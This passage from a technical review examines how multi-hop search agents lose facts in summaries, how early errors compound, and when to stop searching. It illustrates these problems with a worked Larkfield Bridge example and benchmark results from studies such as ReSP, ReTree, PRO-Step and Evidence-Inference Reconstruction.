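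The summariser may also record a guess as a finding. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. In one summary, the summariser named *Savannah* as the television series "that matches the criteria", then wrote that it had not identified an actor the criteria required. In another, it concluded that an author's city was Bath because "Bath UK author" kept appearing in the search queries, even though the websites contained nothing to verify this. The agent had presumably written those queries itself, so the summariser was treating the agent's guess as evidence for that same guess.

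Finally, a summary may omit failed searches, and the agent may then repeat them. In another of Wan and colleagues' examples, the summary noted that the evidence didn't confirm a researcher's identity, but not which lines of inquiry had already failed. ReSP's local memory partly protects against this. Its prompt tells the model to reply "No" when it can't answer a sub-question, and the system stores the sub-question with that reply.

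### What the missing date changes

In the Larkfield case, the summary of passage A left out "until 1961". The omission was reasonable, since the question doesn't ask about dates, but those words were a hint that somebody else may have been chief engineer afterwards. Without them, nothing in the memory gives the system a reason to look for a successor, so it stops once it has found Voss's university.

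Now suppose a later search returns passage C. If the summary had kept the date, the two passages would be consistent, because Voss held the post until 1961 and Tom Ilves held it when the bridge opened in 1963. The system could conclude that the bridge had at least two chief engineers and that the question doesn't specify which one. It could then look for Ilves's university and report both answers.

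Without the date, the memory contains two names for the same post. The model may treat this as a contradiction, assume that Voss and Ilves shared the job, or choose one of them. It might choose correctly, but it can't tell from the memory that one followed the other. The omission matters because passages A and C arrive in different rounds, and the first is gone by the time the second appears. If they had arrived together, the summariser could have compared them before writing anything.

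A running summary might record the date in round one and drop it in round two. Checking only the first version against passage A would not reveal the omission.

### ReSP's instruction to support a prediction

To write ReSP's global memory, the model is prompted to act as a professional writer and produce a passage that can "support the given prediction about the question". But the prompt contains no prediction, since its only inputs, according to Jiang and colleagues, are the retrieved passages and the original question. The wording may have come from another task, in which the model had to justify a candidate answer it was given.

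A model given this instruction could ignore the missing prediction and just summarise, or it could take a prediction from memory or from the first plausible name in the passages and write in support of it. The prompt has no instruction to include evidence against the prediction or to report that the passages don't settle the question. It calls all five "supporting passages", although some may well be irrelevant. For the Larkfield question, the obvious prediction is Voss, and the summary could leave out "until 1961" because it doesn't support that answer.

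The same prompt instructs the model to use only the information in the passages, which should discourage outright invention. It does less to prevent selective reporting, because a summary can be one-sided even if every sentence in it is true. These points are inferred from the prompt's wording, not from measured effects. An easy test would be to replace the sentence with a neutral request for relevant facts, dates and contrary evidence, and leave the rest of ReSP unchanged.

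*Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) uses a more careful prompt. The system labels each item in memory as either a retrieved fact or the system's own prediction. When the model condenses the memory, it has to remove any predictions that the retrieved facts contradict.

### Evidence from question answering

Wan and colleagues examined the summaries from 15 failed BrowseComp runs. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight search model from 2025, ran the searches, and a Qwen3 model of similar size wrote the summaries. The summaries stated uncertain things as definite in ten runs, made overly absolute claims in nine, left out failed searches in seven, and left out key findings in seven. A run could have several of these errors. The sample is very small, and the study did not compare these runs with successful ones, whose summaries may have contained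 just as many errors. The counts therefore don't show how often such errors cause a wrong answer.

A larger experiment in the same paper ran each method twice on 128 BrowseComp questions. One method deleted the agent's history whenever it reached twelve rounds. Another did the same but left a summary in its place. Two others were versions of these that also kept the last six rounds word for word. All the runs shared the same first twelve steps.

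| What the agent kept (Tongyi DeepResearch, 2025) | Overall accuracy | Answered before the step limit | Accuracy of those early answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Summary only | 27.7% | 63.7% | 37.4% |
| Last six rounds | 29.3% | 30.9% | 61.0% |
| Last six rounds and summary | 28.1% | 30.8% | 63.3% |

With only a summary, the agent answered early more than twice as often, and its early answers were much less accurate. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled it. That is plausible, but part of the drop probably occurred because an agent that answers 64% of the questions early will include harder ones than an agent that answers 29%. The share of all questions answered early and correctly (the product of the last two columns) rose from about 16% to 24%, and overall accuracy did not fall. The experiment is weaker evidence that summaries make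 an agent worse at answering than that they make it more confident.

Wu and colleagues built IterSynth-8B on Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, and inspected a sample of its wrong answers. Besides the missing links on GAIA, they found BrowseComp runs in which search results conflicted and the synthesiser relied on a source that looked authoritative but was wrong, which affected how it interpreted later evidence. They give no counts for either pattern.

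Replacing only the trained synthesiser, which writes the summaries, with the original Qwen3-8B lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 58.9% to 41.5%. Replacing only the planner, which writes the queries, lowered it to 17.8%, so poor queries reduced accuracy far more than poor summaries did. Lost facts may not explain all of the first drop, because the untrained synthesiser may also have written summaries in a form that was hard for the planner to use.

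Final accuracy can hide losses in a summary. *AWM* (2026) checked whether agents that answer questions about long documents had recorded enough in their memory to support their answers. In 43 of 172 correct runs (25%), the memory alone was not enough. The agents could also read the document pages, which may be how they still answered correctly. In ReSP, such a loss would more often lead to a wrong answer, or to a right one that the model already knew.

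### Evidence from other agent tasks

The more controlled experiments come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as sending messages in simulated apps. In August 2026, Min, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how a running summary changed an agent's next action. MiniMax-M3, a model from 2026, served as both agent and summariser. Each time the agent updated its summary, they compared its likely next actions in four conditions:

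1. The agent had its full history.
2. It had the old summary and the new events in full.
3. It had the updated summary, which covered the new events.
4. It had the old summary alone, without the new events.

They sampled 24 next actions in each condition and measured how far the mix of actions differed from the mix with the full history. On their scale, 0 means the same mix and 1 means no overlap:

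$$d(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities over possible actions *a*. After a correction for random variation, the distance was 0.149 with the new events in full, 0.233 with the updated summary and 0.289 without the new events. Summarising the new events kept only about 40% of the effect of including them in full ((0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149)).

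The agent's behaviour also got worse in ways that are easier to interpret. In a separate test, Min and colleagues had the agent continue from the same point with new events either in full or summarised. With the summary, the app blocked or rejected 0.108 more of the agent's actions on average at the first step, and the agent later repeated more of its earlier actions. When they shortened the text the agent could carry, performance fell more sharply on longer tasks, as one would expect if losses accumulate. They couldn't tell whether facts were missing from the summary or the agent had failed to use them.

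Min and Chen tested the summariser from OpenClaw, an agent system, with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 90 AppWorld tasks with three runs each. An automatic judge found no source for 17.9% of the 26,881 entries in the summaries. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, and 67.7% for open to-do items. The judge tended to reject entries when in doubt, so these figures are upper limits.

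Language models following a written protocol traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a particular summary entry. No earlier output from the apps supported 22 of these entries, and three contradicted an output. The 35 runs came from only ten task scenarios, so the failures are not all independent.

These summaries mostly got the facts right but were wrong about what to do next. These errors may matter less in ReSP, where a separate step writes the next sub-question. They matter more for search agents whose summaries also contain plans. Min and Chen collected 29 summarising prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 asked for decisions or next steps.

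### Why systems summarise anyway

A system that keeps everything instead of summarising can run out of room. Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) on 100 BrowseComp questions with their full search history and a limit of 64,000 tokens. Between 59% and 65% of the runs reached the limit before giving an answer. The researchers chose this limit, and many models can now take in much more text. But a fact can get lost in a long text even when the text fits, as happened with the methods compared against ReSP when they received more passages.

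Wan and colleagues found that models with long histories also tend to imitate their own earlier responses, and that deleting old rounds reduces this. Across eight games and other agent tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 out of 100 with its full history, 68.8 with summaries, and 68.9 when the system deleted old rounds without summarising them. Much of the benefit of summarising may therefore come from deleting text rather than from the summary itself. On BrowseComp, too, a summary did not improve results once the agent had its last six rounds.

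Summarising doesn't always help. On the shorter AppWorld tasks that Min and Chen used for their main tests, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% with the full history and 76.8% with summaries. The full history peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, which such a model can easily handle. Summaries make more sense when the history is too long to keep or long enough to confuse the model.

### Removing entries without a source

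Min and Chen's repair, source-judged compaction, checks each new summary before the agent sees it:

1. The usual summariser writes a summary as a list of short entries.
2. For each entry, the system finds related passages in the history that the summary is about to replace.
3. A judge model estimates the probability that the entry contains information from those passages or from the previous summary.
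4. The system deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as they are.

They tested it on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs.

| Benchmark and model (2026) | Full history | Ordinary summary | Unsupported entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
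| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The repair helped in all four settings by this measure, though average accuracy fell by one point in the last. Using a separate judge model was important, because when the summarising model judged its own entries, results were worse than with no repair in three of the four settings.

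In Min and Chen's labelled sample, unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%), so the filter removes many true statements. That did little harm in these tests, where the agent could always reread its instructions. The filter also can't restore details that a summary left out. "Mara Voss was chief engineer of the Larkfield Bridge" would pass because passage A supports it, but the date would still be missing.

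### Keeping the original passages

A system can recover an omitted fact only if the original text still exists. *EdgeMem* (2026) traces 27 failures of memory systems from the original conversation to the answer, and concludes that only information lost while writing the memory is unrecoverable in principle. If the original text is stored but a search misses it, another search may still find it.

Storing the original text instead of summaries can reduce the loss of accuracy, but agents may still fail to retrieve the right passage. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compared agents that stored their own notes with agents that stored chunks of the original text. The agents with notes lost 58.4 percentage points of accuracy, and about 80% of that loss came from writing the notes. The agents with chunks lost 45.0 points. Almost none of that loss came from storing the chunks,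 but 81% came from failing to retrieve the right one.

*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a short working summary with an archive of everything the agent has done and seen. Summary entries can link to the records they are based on. When a test fails or the agent reopens finished work, the system puts the linked records back into the agent's context.

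The test used a DeepSeek model on 150 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, with three runs per task. A version that could bring back only the records behind current entries solved 80.0% of the tasks. Letting it also bring back records behind finished work raised this to 86.9%, with almost no change in the number of tokens used. An agent with its full history solved 68.0% and used about eight times as many tokens.

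Neither this archive nor source-judged compaction has the same direct support in multi-hop question answering, because both were tested on apps, office work and code. But the archive would suit the Larkfield case well. If the entry about Voss had a link to passage A, the arrival of passage C could prompt the system to reread A and find "until 1961". This depends on passage C arriving, because nothing else would prompt the system to reread A.

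For a system as small as ReSP, it may be simpler to let the answering step read the original passages. These totalled only about 510 words per question on HotpotQA, which is very little for a current model. ReSP beat IRCoT, which kept its passages whole, but a model stronger than Llama-3-8B may be much less distracted by irrelevant passages.

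## How an early mistake affects later steps

A wrong entry in the working summary can do more harm than a missing one, because the system bases its next query on the wrong entry. Suppose the Larkfield question had asked about the chief engineer at the time the bridge opened. The right answer would then be Leeds, which the system would reach through passages C and D. But the first search returns only passage A, the summary leaves out "until 1961", and the system wrongly records Mara Voss as the linking entity.

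As before, the next query asks about Voss and returns passage B. The judging step counts this as a success because the sub-question now has an answer and a supporting passage. Passage B confirms that Voss studied at Delft, but it doesn't show whether she was chief engineer in 1963, which is the point the system got wrong. Every step now has a source, so the system stops and answers "Delft".

More searching might not help, because every later query is based on the wrong name. The retriever favours passages that match the query, so the system collects more and more pages about Voss. Passage C, which could expose the mistake, is less likely to turn up than in round one.

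Kang and Li (2026) give a real example in *DeFT-RAG*. The question was who owns the record label of the guitarist who performed on the *Top Gun* theme. LogicRAG, a system that writes its sub-questions in advance, planned to look up the label of the theme's composer instead, and it answered with the owner of the wrong label. DeFT-RAG writes each sub-question only after answering the one before, so no sub-question depends on a name it hasn't found yet, though the name it finds can still be wrong.

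A mistake can also spread from one question to another. DeFT-RAG can store its answers to sub-questions and reuse them when a later question needs the same fact. With GPT-4o-mini (2024), this store supplied 23.1% of the answers to sub-questions over 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Final accuracy was 64.2% with the store and 62.9% without it, so any errors that spread this way did not lower accuracy overall.

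### A simple model of compounding

If a system gets each hop wrong with probability *e*, whatever happened at the other hops, a chain of *n* hops survives with the probability that Trivedi and colleagues used in their argument about shortcuts:

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

If the system repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do any harm, each hop fails for good with probability *e*(1 − *c*), and

$$P = (1 - e(1 - c))^n$$

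With an error rate of 0.15 per hop, a four-hop chain has a 52% chance of finishing without an unrepaired error if the system repairs none of its errors, and a 73% chance if it repairs half. Repairing half the errors has the same effect as making half as many. For 90% of these chains to finish without an unrepaired error, the system would have to repair about 83% of its errors.

The first formula requires only that the risk of error at each hop is always *e* when all the earlier hops were right, which is slightly weaker than full independence. The effect of a wrong hop on later ones doesn't matter here, because the chain has already failed. But even a constant risk is unrealistic, partly because questions differ in difficulty. If half of them have an error rate of 0.05 per hop and the other half 0.25, the average is still 0.15, but 57% of four-hop chains succeed instead of 52%, because most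 of the chains for easy questions succeed.

In practice, long chains can do much worse than the formula predicts. Kang and Li counted how often DeFT-RAG, again with GPT-4o-mini, gave the model every passage a MuSiQue question needed. It did so for 76% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 18% of four-hop questions. If each hop had succeeded at the rate the two-hop figure implies, the three-hop and four-hop figures would have been 66% and 58%. IRCoT fell even faster, from 76% to 37% to 7%. These figures measure whether the model received the passages it needed, not whether it got each hop right. The three groups also contain different questions, so the longer questions may have been harder at every hop.

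The repair term is even more doubtful, because it assumes that every error is equally likely to be repaired. In the Larkfield case, repair becomes less likely after the mistake, since queries about Voss are unlikely to return passage C. A late repair also has to correct any steps that relied on the mistake. *P* is also not a prediction of accuracy, because a model can remember or guess the right answer after the chain has failed.

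### Repeating an earlier wrong answer

In November 2026, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested what models do when their own wrong answer is already in the conversation. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Four open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 first answered the questions without any evidence. Whenever a model got one wrong, the researchers kept that answer and later put it back into the conversation in one of three forms:

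- a tentative guess by the model
- a firm answer by the model
- a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it

For comparison, the models also answered each question with no earlier answer in the conversation. The researchers combined these variants with four levels of evidence: none, text on the same topic, text from relevant documents that lacked the answer, and text that contained the answer. This part of the study covered 709 questions and 26,665 test conditions, and the models could not search.

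The table shows what happened when the answer was in the text. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier answer | Change with the model's own firm answer | Change with an insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 73.2% | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 | −12.6 |

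The 32.9-point loss occurred in one model, which was also the weakest of the four to begin with. The other three were barely affected by their own earlier mistake once their input contained the answer. Nemotron answered 383 questions correctly when the conversation contained no earlier answer. It returned to its old mistake on 82 of these when the conversation presented that mistake as its own firm answer, and on 166 when the user insisted on it.

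gpt-oss reacted differently to the insistent user. It lost 67 correct answers, but 34 of them turned into abstentions and only 19 into the old mistake. The scoring counted a refusal to confirm the user's claim as an abstention, so some of these losses were fairly sensible replies. The insistent version also changed the speaker, the wording and the request all at once, and Pagadala and colleagues point out that they can't separate these effects.

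The results with weaker evidence are more relevant to the middle of a multi-hop search, when the system doesn't have the final answer yet. With text from relevant documents that lacked the answer, 53.2% of the definite answers repeated the model's firm earlier mistake, compared with 81.8% when the text was only on the same topic. Gemma had abstained on 383 questions when it had only same-topic text and no earlier answer. Once its firm wrong answer was in the conversation, it gave that answer to 160 of them. In a search loop, a guess that gets into the working summary could likewise lead the system to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have said it didn't know yet.

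### Right evidence, no correction

Pagadala and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search tools. On 100 questions, a tentative wrong answer at the start raised the share of runs that ended with that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. But overall accuracy fell only slightly for Qwen3.5, from 29% to 26%, and rose for Nemotron, from 13% to 19%. The wrong answer had no detectable effect on which pages the agents retrieved.

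The study does not show that early mistakes steer later searches, possibly because it planted a wrong final answer rather than a wrong linking entity. An agent can ignore a suggested final answer while it works on the first hop, but it needs a name from that hop to write the query for the second.

The next tests used only 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, with one run per question in each condition. In one test, the researchers put the gold page at the top of the agent's first search results, which showed its title and a 500-character preview. The agent had to open the page to read the rest. Agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and on whether the wrong answer was present. In a separate comparison on the 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of gold documents found by 8.6 points,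 but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

In another test, the agents had passages in their instructions from the start. When these passages settled the question, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than when they didn't. But in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passages, Nemotron kept searching until its limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer, even when the system prompted it for one and removed the search tools. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave an answer the scorer could read. With the same passages and questions but no search tools, it was right 89% of the time. The evidence was good enough, and the option to keep searching seems to have lowered Nemotron's accuracy.

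The agents also left pages unopened and failed to finish when the conversation contained no earlier wrong answer, so these failures are not effects of an early mistake. But they help explain why a mistake can persist after the agents receive evidence against it.

### Tracing errors through long runs

Another approach is to go through complete runs and look for errors that rest on earlier errors. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, did this for six deep-research agents from 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions, and they sort the errors into four types:

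- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that its sources don't support, or cites the wrong source for it.
- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it.
- **Intent:** the agent's plan misreads the question or ignores part of it.
- **Propagation:** a later action rests on an earlier unsupported claim.

The researchers split each run into single claims and actions, and used language models to check the claims against the retrieved documents. To detect errors that spread to later steps, they gave a model each action with the question, the earlier actions and the most relevant earlier findings. The model judged whether the action was reasonable in itself but relied on an unsupported claim.

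Such actions were rare, making up 0.2% to 1.8% of all actions in the five agents whose plans were visible. But the 20 runs that two people checked by hand averaged about 155 actions, so these rates amount to between 0.3 and 2.7 such actions per run, and a single one can spoil an answer. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 questions on which two other agents had made many errors, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

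For three of the agents, the researchers also linked unsupported claims into chains, joining two claims if a model judged that the later one followed from the earlier one. With the Gemini and OpenAI agents, over 57% of the earlier claims in linked pairs came in the first third of the run, and the paper describes a "domino effect".

This is weak evidence for one. If two false claims agree, the earlier one need not have caused the later one, since the agent may have misread the same page twice. To establish a cause, the researchers would have had to correct the first claim and run the rest again. The timing is also less striking than it looks, because the earlier error in a link is bound to come early. If errors fell evenly over the run and the links joined random pairs of them, the earlier error of a pair would fall in the first third with probability

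$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

which is almost the reported figure.

The agents drew much more on what they retrieved early in a run than on what they retrieved late. They also tended to neglect more of the relevant material later, even when the search results improved. Zhan and colleagues call this the anchor effect. In a test on 20 questions, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent left the pattern almost unchanged. If an agent makes less use of late evidence, a wrong linking entity from the first search is more likely to remain uncorrected.

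### Scoring each step

The possible repairs differ in when somebody or something has to notice the mistake. The earliest opportunity is the step at which the system makes it. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a search model to take better steps, as judged by a second model:

1. A search model produced 31,728 runs on 2,000 questions.
2. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, labelled each of the 109,664 steps as good or bad and gave a reason. It knew the correct answers.
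3. A smaller model learned to produce such reasons and labels without knowing the answers.
4. The researchers let the search model try several next steps at each point. They ranked the steps by the smaller model's labels and by the quality of the answers they led to, and trained the search model to prefer the better ones.

QwQ-32B labelled 36% of the steps as bad, with rates of 29% for searches and 54% for answers. It also labelled the steps after a bad one, because a new query can correct a search that has gone wrong. Earlier step-labelling methods, mostly designed for mathematics, discarded every step after the first error.

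With Qwen2.5-7B (2024) as the search model, training on both step labels and answers gave an average F1 of 44.1 over five benchmarks, compared with 41.9 for training on answers alone. On MuSiQue, which has the longest chains and should benefit most, F1 was 22.4 either way. Average exact match also varied with the weight given to the step labels. It was 32.7% with a weight of 0, 34.5% with 0.3, 31.4% with 0.5 and 33.4% with 1.0. The lack of a consistent trend suggests that part of the gain is noise.

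Kim and colleagues also looked at runs in which the first search missed the gold passage but a later one found it. In these runs, PRO-Step answered 52.8% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, and Search-R1, which learned only from final answers, answered 47.4% correctly. On MuSiQue, the figures were 38.5% and 38.4%. The two models' runs cover different questions, and the comparison leaves out every run that never found the passage, so it doesn't show how often either model recovers.

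The method assumes that a bad step is recognisable when it happens. A scorer that reads passage A in full might reject Voss because of the phrase "until 1961". If passage A gave no date, the step would look good. Reasoning is even harder to judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) relabelled 500 of the steps, it agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of answers and 77% of searches, but on only 56% of reasoning steps, which is little better than chance.

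### Withdrawing conclusions after a correction

Sometimes a mistake becomes visible only when a later passage contradicts it. Correcting the wrong entry is then not enough, because the memory may still contain conclusions drawn from it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory*, state the requirement formally. If Dep(*f*) stands for everything in the memory that derives from a fact *f*, then a correction of *f* should satisfy

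$$\text{Dep}(f) \subseteq \text{Removed} \cup \text{Rewritten}$$

The ReTree system stores the search as a tree. Each retrieval adds a node with the new facts, their sources and a fresh summary of at most 140 words. When a new fact seems to contradict an old one, a second call to the model checks whether both concern the same thing at the same time and whether the new fact has better support. If so, ReTree goes back to the node that added the old fact, replaces the fact, rewrites that node's summary, deletes every node after it and resumes the search from there.

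In the Larkfield case, passage C would lead ReTree back to the entry about Voss. ReTree would then replace her with Tom Ilves, delete the node about Delft and search for the university where Ilves studied. A system that only replaced the name could produce a summary in which Ilves is the chief engineer but Delft is still the answer.

Yang and colleagues built such a system as a control, with the same conflict detector and the same limit on summaries. With Qwen3-8B (2025), ReTree correctly answered 44.0% of 2,149 questions from four benchmarks, and the control answered 40.4%. ReTree scored 2.2 to 4.7 points higher on each benchmark and used 10–13% more tokens.

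The gain is surprisingly large, though, because ReTree went back to an earlier node in only 9.6% to 17.5% of runs, depending on the benchmark. The two systems should behave alike in the other runs, so going back would have to turn at least a fifth of the affected runs from wrong to right to raise overall accuracy by 3.6 points. That is possible, but the researchers ran each system once, on live web search, so some of the difference may be chance.

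ReTree also deletes every later node, including those unrelated to the corrected fact, so a false alarm can discard good evidence. It can't act until the system finds the contradiction, and the system may never retrieve passage C because all its queries are about Voss.

### Answering afresh from the source text

The third way is not to look for the mistake at all. In September 2026, Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, proposed a system that discards its own conclusions before it answers. During the search, the model keeps a list of what it still needs and a list of what it has concluded, and uses both to decide what to read next. Separately, the system stores an exact copy of every sentence the model has read. At the end, a new call to the same model receives only the question and those sentences:

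$$\text{final answer} = \text{Generate}(Q, E)$$

where *Q* is the question and *E* the stored source text. This is nearly the opposite of ReSP, which answers from its notes.

One test question asks who the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, was. The passages name his mother, Eleanor de Bohun, and her sister, Mary de Bohun. In a demonstration run, the model read both facts and still chose the wrong person. A fresh model call gave the right answer, Mary. Under Reflexion, a method in which the model restarts the whole run with advice it has written for itself, the model read the same facts five times and named Humphrey's mother as his aunt each time.

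Diehl and Lim tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, both from 2025, on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. For each question, the model chose what to read from the ten or twenty paragraphs that come with it. The table gives averages over both models and all three benchmarks.

| Method (Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, 2025) | F1 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
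| Ordinary loop | 47.9 | 3.2 |
| Check every action before taking it | 47.5 | 35.3 |
| Reflexion, up to five attempts | 58.6 | 12.4 |
| Answer afresh from source text | 66.9 | 4.9 |

Checking every action took eleven times as many calls as the ordinary loop and did not improve results. Reflexion had an unfair advantage because the experimenters used the correct answer to tell it when to stop. It still did worse on average than answering from scratch.

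The methods also differ in other ways, so the best evidence is a comparison within the same runs. In a further experiment, the models searched 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs to answer the HotpotQA questions. In the 909 GPT-4.1 Mini runs where the model submitted an answer during the search, that answer had an average F1 of 43.6, while the fresh answer from the same evidence averaged 64.8. Answering afresh produced 254 new exact matches and lost 33. For Haiku 4.5, the gain was 6.9 points over 409 runs. Diehl and Lim acknowledge that some of the gain may come from wording, because a short answer in the expected form scores higher than a long one with the same meaning.

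These results suggest that a system can still answer correctly after an intermediate error if it keeps the evidence. They also fit Pagadala and colleagues' findings, since a model can't copy an earlier answer it never sees. But generating a new answer can't make up for a necessary page that the system never read. Of the 2,758 answers in the main tests that did not match the reference exactly, 45% came from runs that had missed at least one necessary paragraph. When the researchers added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, 26.8% of those answers became exact matches. Repeating the call without the paragraphs corrected only 1.4%. In the other 55%, the model had read everything it needed and still gave a wrong or differently worded answer.

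Diehl and Lim also tried adding a form of dependency tracking to their system, with extra calls that revised any conclusion whose basis had changed. F1 fell in five of six comparisons, by 1.3 to 5.1 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ReTree result. The final call never receives the conclusions, so correcting them can only help by improving the choice of what to read. With the extra calls in place, scores were also about the same in most cases whether or not they applied the revisions, so the loss probably came from other parts of the procedure.

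In the Larkfield case, a fresh call would receive passages A and B in full. The model could infer from "until 1961" that Voss had left before the bridge opened, and avoid answering "Delft". But it would need passages C and D to answer "Leeds", and the system's queries were all about Voss.

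## Deciding when to stop searching

After each round, a system must decide whether to search again or answer. ReSP has the model decide by answering a yes-or-no question about its two memories. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026), a survey, describes three families of stopping rule: a fixed budget (of searches, tokens or time), a measure of the model's confidence, and a separate check on the evidence.

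A system can stop before it has enough evidence. A Larkfield run that ends after passage A has found the chief engineer but not her university. A system can also keep searching after passages A and B have answered the question, which wastes time and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the collection has a page about another Mara Voss, who studied in Ghent, a third search might return it, and the model might change "Delft" to "Ghent".

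The choice is hard because the system must make it without the results of the next search. Stopping after round two is correct if the collection contains only passages A and B, but too early if it also contains passage C, even though the system has retrieved the same evidence in both cases.

### Why one wrong "stop" is enough

Many systems base the decision on a score. After round *t*, a judge gives the evidence a score *s*, and the system stops at the first round whose score reaches a threshold *θ*:

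$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \ge \theta\}$$

Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, points out that this makes stopping a sequential problem. If the judge fails to recognise sufficient evidence, it can still do so after the next search, but if it wrongly accepts insufficient evidence, the run ends and no later score counts.

Suppose a question needs four rounds, and the judge would score them 0.40, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, the judge is right about every round except the second, so it is 75% accurate. But that one error makes the system stop before rounds three and four. A threshold of 0.9 would prevent this, but it would also make the system search to its limit on any question whose score never reaches 0.9.

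Even a fairly reliable judge will often stop a long search too soon, because small risks add up over rounds just as they do over hops. If it has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping the search at each round with insufficient evidence, and these errors are independent, the search will end too early 27% of the time over three such rounds and 41% over five. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark with misleading evidence, derives the same kind of risk for an agent that has seen a false claim and may stop at any unresolved stage. A larger search budget doesn't help an agent that has already stopped.

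### Searches after the answer was within reach

Luo first measured how often Search-R1, the agent trained by reinforcement learning, searches for too long. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and could search up to four times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. At the start of each run and after every search, a separate model call (the probe) answered the question from the passages retrieved so far. The agent never saw these answers, so they couldn't influence the run.

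Of the agent's 523 searches, 143 (27.3%), spread across 70 questions, came when the probe already had the right answer. The agent still finished with the right answer on 60 of these questions, so the extra searches only added time. It finished with a wrong answer on the other 10, which Luo counts as harmed by further search, though the agent and the probe received different prompts, which may explain some of the differences.

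Not all of the 143 searches were wasteful. The probe answered 37 questions (18.5%) correctly with no passages, presumably from memory or by guessing, so up to 37 of the 143 may have been the first search of a run. Skipping those would have left the answer with no evidence behind it.

On this benchmark, better stopping could save many searches but improve accuracy only a little. If every run had stopped as soon as the probe was right, exact match would have risen from 46.5% to 51.5%. The other 48.5% of questions would still have been wrong, because the probe never had the right answer. Perfect stopping could also have removed 131 searches, a quarter of the total, without losing any of the agent's right answers.

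Larger agents also search for too long. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that their six agents, built on models from 2025 and 2026, usually retrieved useful evidence early in a run or not at all. Successful runs ended soon afterwards, while failed runs went on far longer without finding the remaining evidence. The researchers estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming that an agent forced to stop would give the same answer. *KARL* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent had the correct answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches.

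Some runs never reach an answer. In Pagadala and colleagues' tests with search tools, Nemotron finished 118 of 203 runs without an answer that the scorer could read, and 106 of those had used all 20 rounds. (In 23 of the 118, the model did give an answer, but in bold type, which the scorer rejected.)

### The cost of over-searching

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search after reaching the correct outcome. This is hard to establish for a single run because a model can be right by luck or alternate between right and wrong answers. They therefore test whether more searching still increases the share of correct responses across whole sets of questions.

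Their benchmark has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about things nobody knows, some contain a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" A model responds correctly to an unanswerable question if it abstains. The measure of cost is Tokens Per Correctness:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q (g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,n_q)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

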